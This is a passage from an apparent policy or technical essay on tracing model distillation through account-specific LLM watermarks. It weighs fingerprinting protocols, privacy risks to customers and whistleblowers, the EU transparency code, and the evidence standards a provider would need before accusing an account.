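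Each half therefore has to be long enough to support an accusation, which doubles the length of the code. The packs also increase the amount of data the provider has to send. Charpentier and colleagues suggest around 100 cards per position for coalitions of about ten. A code for a million users and ten colluders would grow from about 49,000 positions to 98,000, and each customer would receive nearly 10 million encrypted keys. Kiayias and colleagues later reduced the communication so that, for large files, the provider sends little more data than the file itself.

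The judge in Charpentier and colleagues' protocol also needs the suspects' cooperation. Pfitzmann and Waidner note that buyers may have forgotten their passwords or died by the time of a trial. With distillation, the provider may know the suspect only by a false name on an account it banned months ago. *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-Repudiation* (Pfitzmann and Sadeghi, 2000) addresses this problem by giving the merchant enough evidence to convince an arbiter without the buyer's help.

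These protocols are hard to apply to a chatbot. They assume a finished work, such as a film, with two versions of each part. A language model chooses each token based on the previous ones, so there are no two finished replies to combine, and the provider normally sees all the text it sends. The protocols suit copies of a model's weights better, because the owner can prepare two versions of each part of the file. For text, a provider could at least deposit its keys and its table of accounts with an outside party before any dispute. This would prevent the provider from rewriting the records to fit a suspect model, but it could still generate text under a customer's key.

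### Privacy and accountability

An account-specific mark would affect ordinary customers as well as distillers. Fu and Russell give the example of a person who has a model rephrase a text to hide who wrote it. If the output carried an identifying mark, anyone able to read it could trace the text to that person's account.

Pfitzmann and Waidner wanted people to be able to buy articles, pictures and music anonymously, because these purchases reveal a lot about their habits and way of life. In their scheme, a buyer registers a pseudonym with an organisation such as a bank. The merchant can learn the buyer's name only by showing evidence from an illegally redistributed copy. They considered the scheme too complex for practical use and presented it mainly to show that such a system could exist.

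The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) encourages providers to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the data attached to AI-generated files. It allows them to log outputs, but only with limited retention and respect for the protection of journalists' sources. Under the code, the logging provision creates no general commitment to keep prompts or monitor users. Signatories must also include any additional information a watermark contains in the results of their detection tool. Read literally, this would require the tool to reveal an account number in the watermark, so a provider that wants to mark accounts might need to put the number in a separate mark or encrypt it.

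Customers also have few ways to check what a mark contains. Anthropic states that Claude's watermark does not identify anyone, but Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people can't test for the watermark and that laboratories tightly control their detectors and keys.

Supporters of identifying marks usually want to use them against fraud and disinformation. Cohen and colleagues describe a chatbot that runs romance scams. Its victims won't check for a watermark, and if one messaging platform bans the chatbot, the scammer can move to another. A mark that led to the scammer's account would let the provider cut off access or help with legal action. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for tracing phishing emails and fraudulent reviews.

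*QuantileMark* (2026) acknowledges the worry about surveillance but considers the risk limited, because the mark has no effect while a text stays private and only the provider can connect it to a user. This offers little reassurance to an anonymous whistleblower, who needs protection when the text becomes public. A court might also order the provider to identify the user. Fu and Russell suggest that identifying marks could reduce surveillance if providers disclosed them, because a provider could shut down a spammer's account without monitoring every customer's requests.

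The balance is less favourable for distillation than for fraud. Giving every account its own mark would more reliably expose ordinary customers who publish their text than it would expose distillers, because an account number is much easier to read from copied text than from a distilled model. A provider could reduce this exposure of ordinary customers by giving separate marks only to groups it already suspects and a common mark to everyone else.

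### What a defensible finding would contain

The consequences of an accusation should determine how much evidence it needs. Fu and Russell consider false positives considerably worse than missed detections, because a provider may wrongly suspend someone's account. Pfitzmann and Waidner likewise consider a wrongful finding of guilt much worse than lost revenue. A weak match may justify a closer look at the logs, but a public accusation or a lawsuit needs much stronger evidence.

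The provider should write down the test before it queries the suspect model. Chang and colleagues begin an audit by naming one subject, such as mathematics, in which the suspect appears to compete with the teacher. They use separate prompts to build the detector and to test the suspect. A provider accusing an account would also have to fix the list of groups, the number of queries and the threshold, and report every test it ran, including those that found no match. Without this record, it could keep changing the subject or the threshold until some group matched.

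A provider can use control models that never saw its text to measure how often the test wrongly reports distillation, but not how often it names the wrong account when a model has learned from the provider. To measure that, the provider has to train student models on mixtures of replies with different accounts' marks, then check that the test names the accounts in each mixture and no others. The student models should resemble the suspect model in size and later training, and the accounts' shares of the text should be as small as those in the real case.

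An independent laboratory should then repeat the test with its own access to the suspect model. The EU code gives independent researchers free access to providers' detection tools, but a tool that checks text for a common mark can't test a model for hundreds of account marks. The provider would have to trust the laboratory with the keys, ideally unlabeled and mixed with decoys so that the laboratory wouldn't know which group the provider suspected. The code also requires signatories to offer digitally signed detection results with a timestamp and a fingerprint of the tested content, and an audit could use the same kind of record.

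Finally, the match should agree with evidence in the logs that the provider did not use to choose its suspects. If the provider suspected a group because its accounts shared payment cards, it can check whether those accounts received enough text on the right subject, before the suspect model came out, to explain the trace. If the mark appears in a rival's mathematics answers but the group asked only about contracts, the provider should look for another explanation before it accuses anyone.
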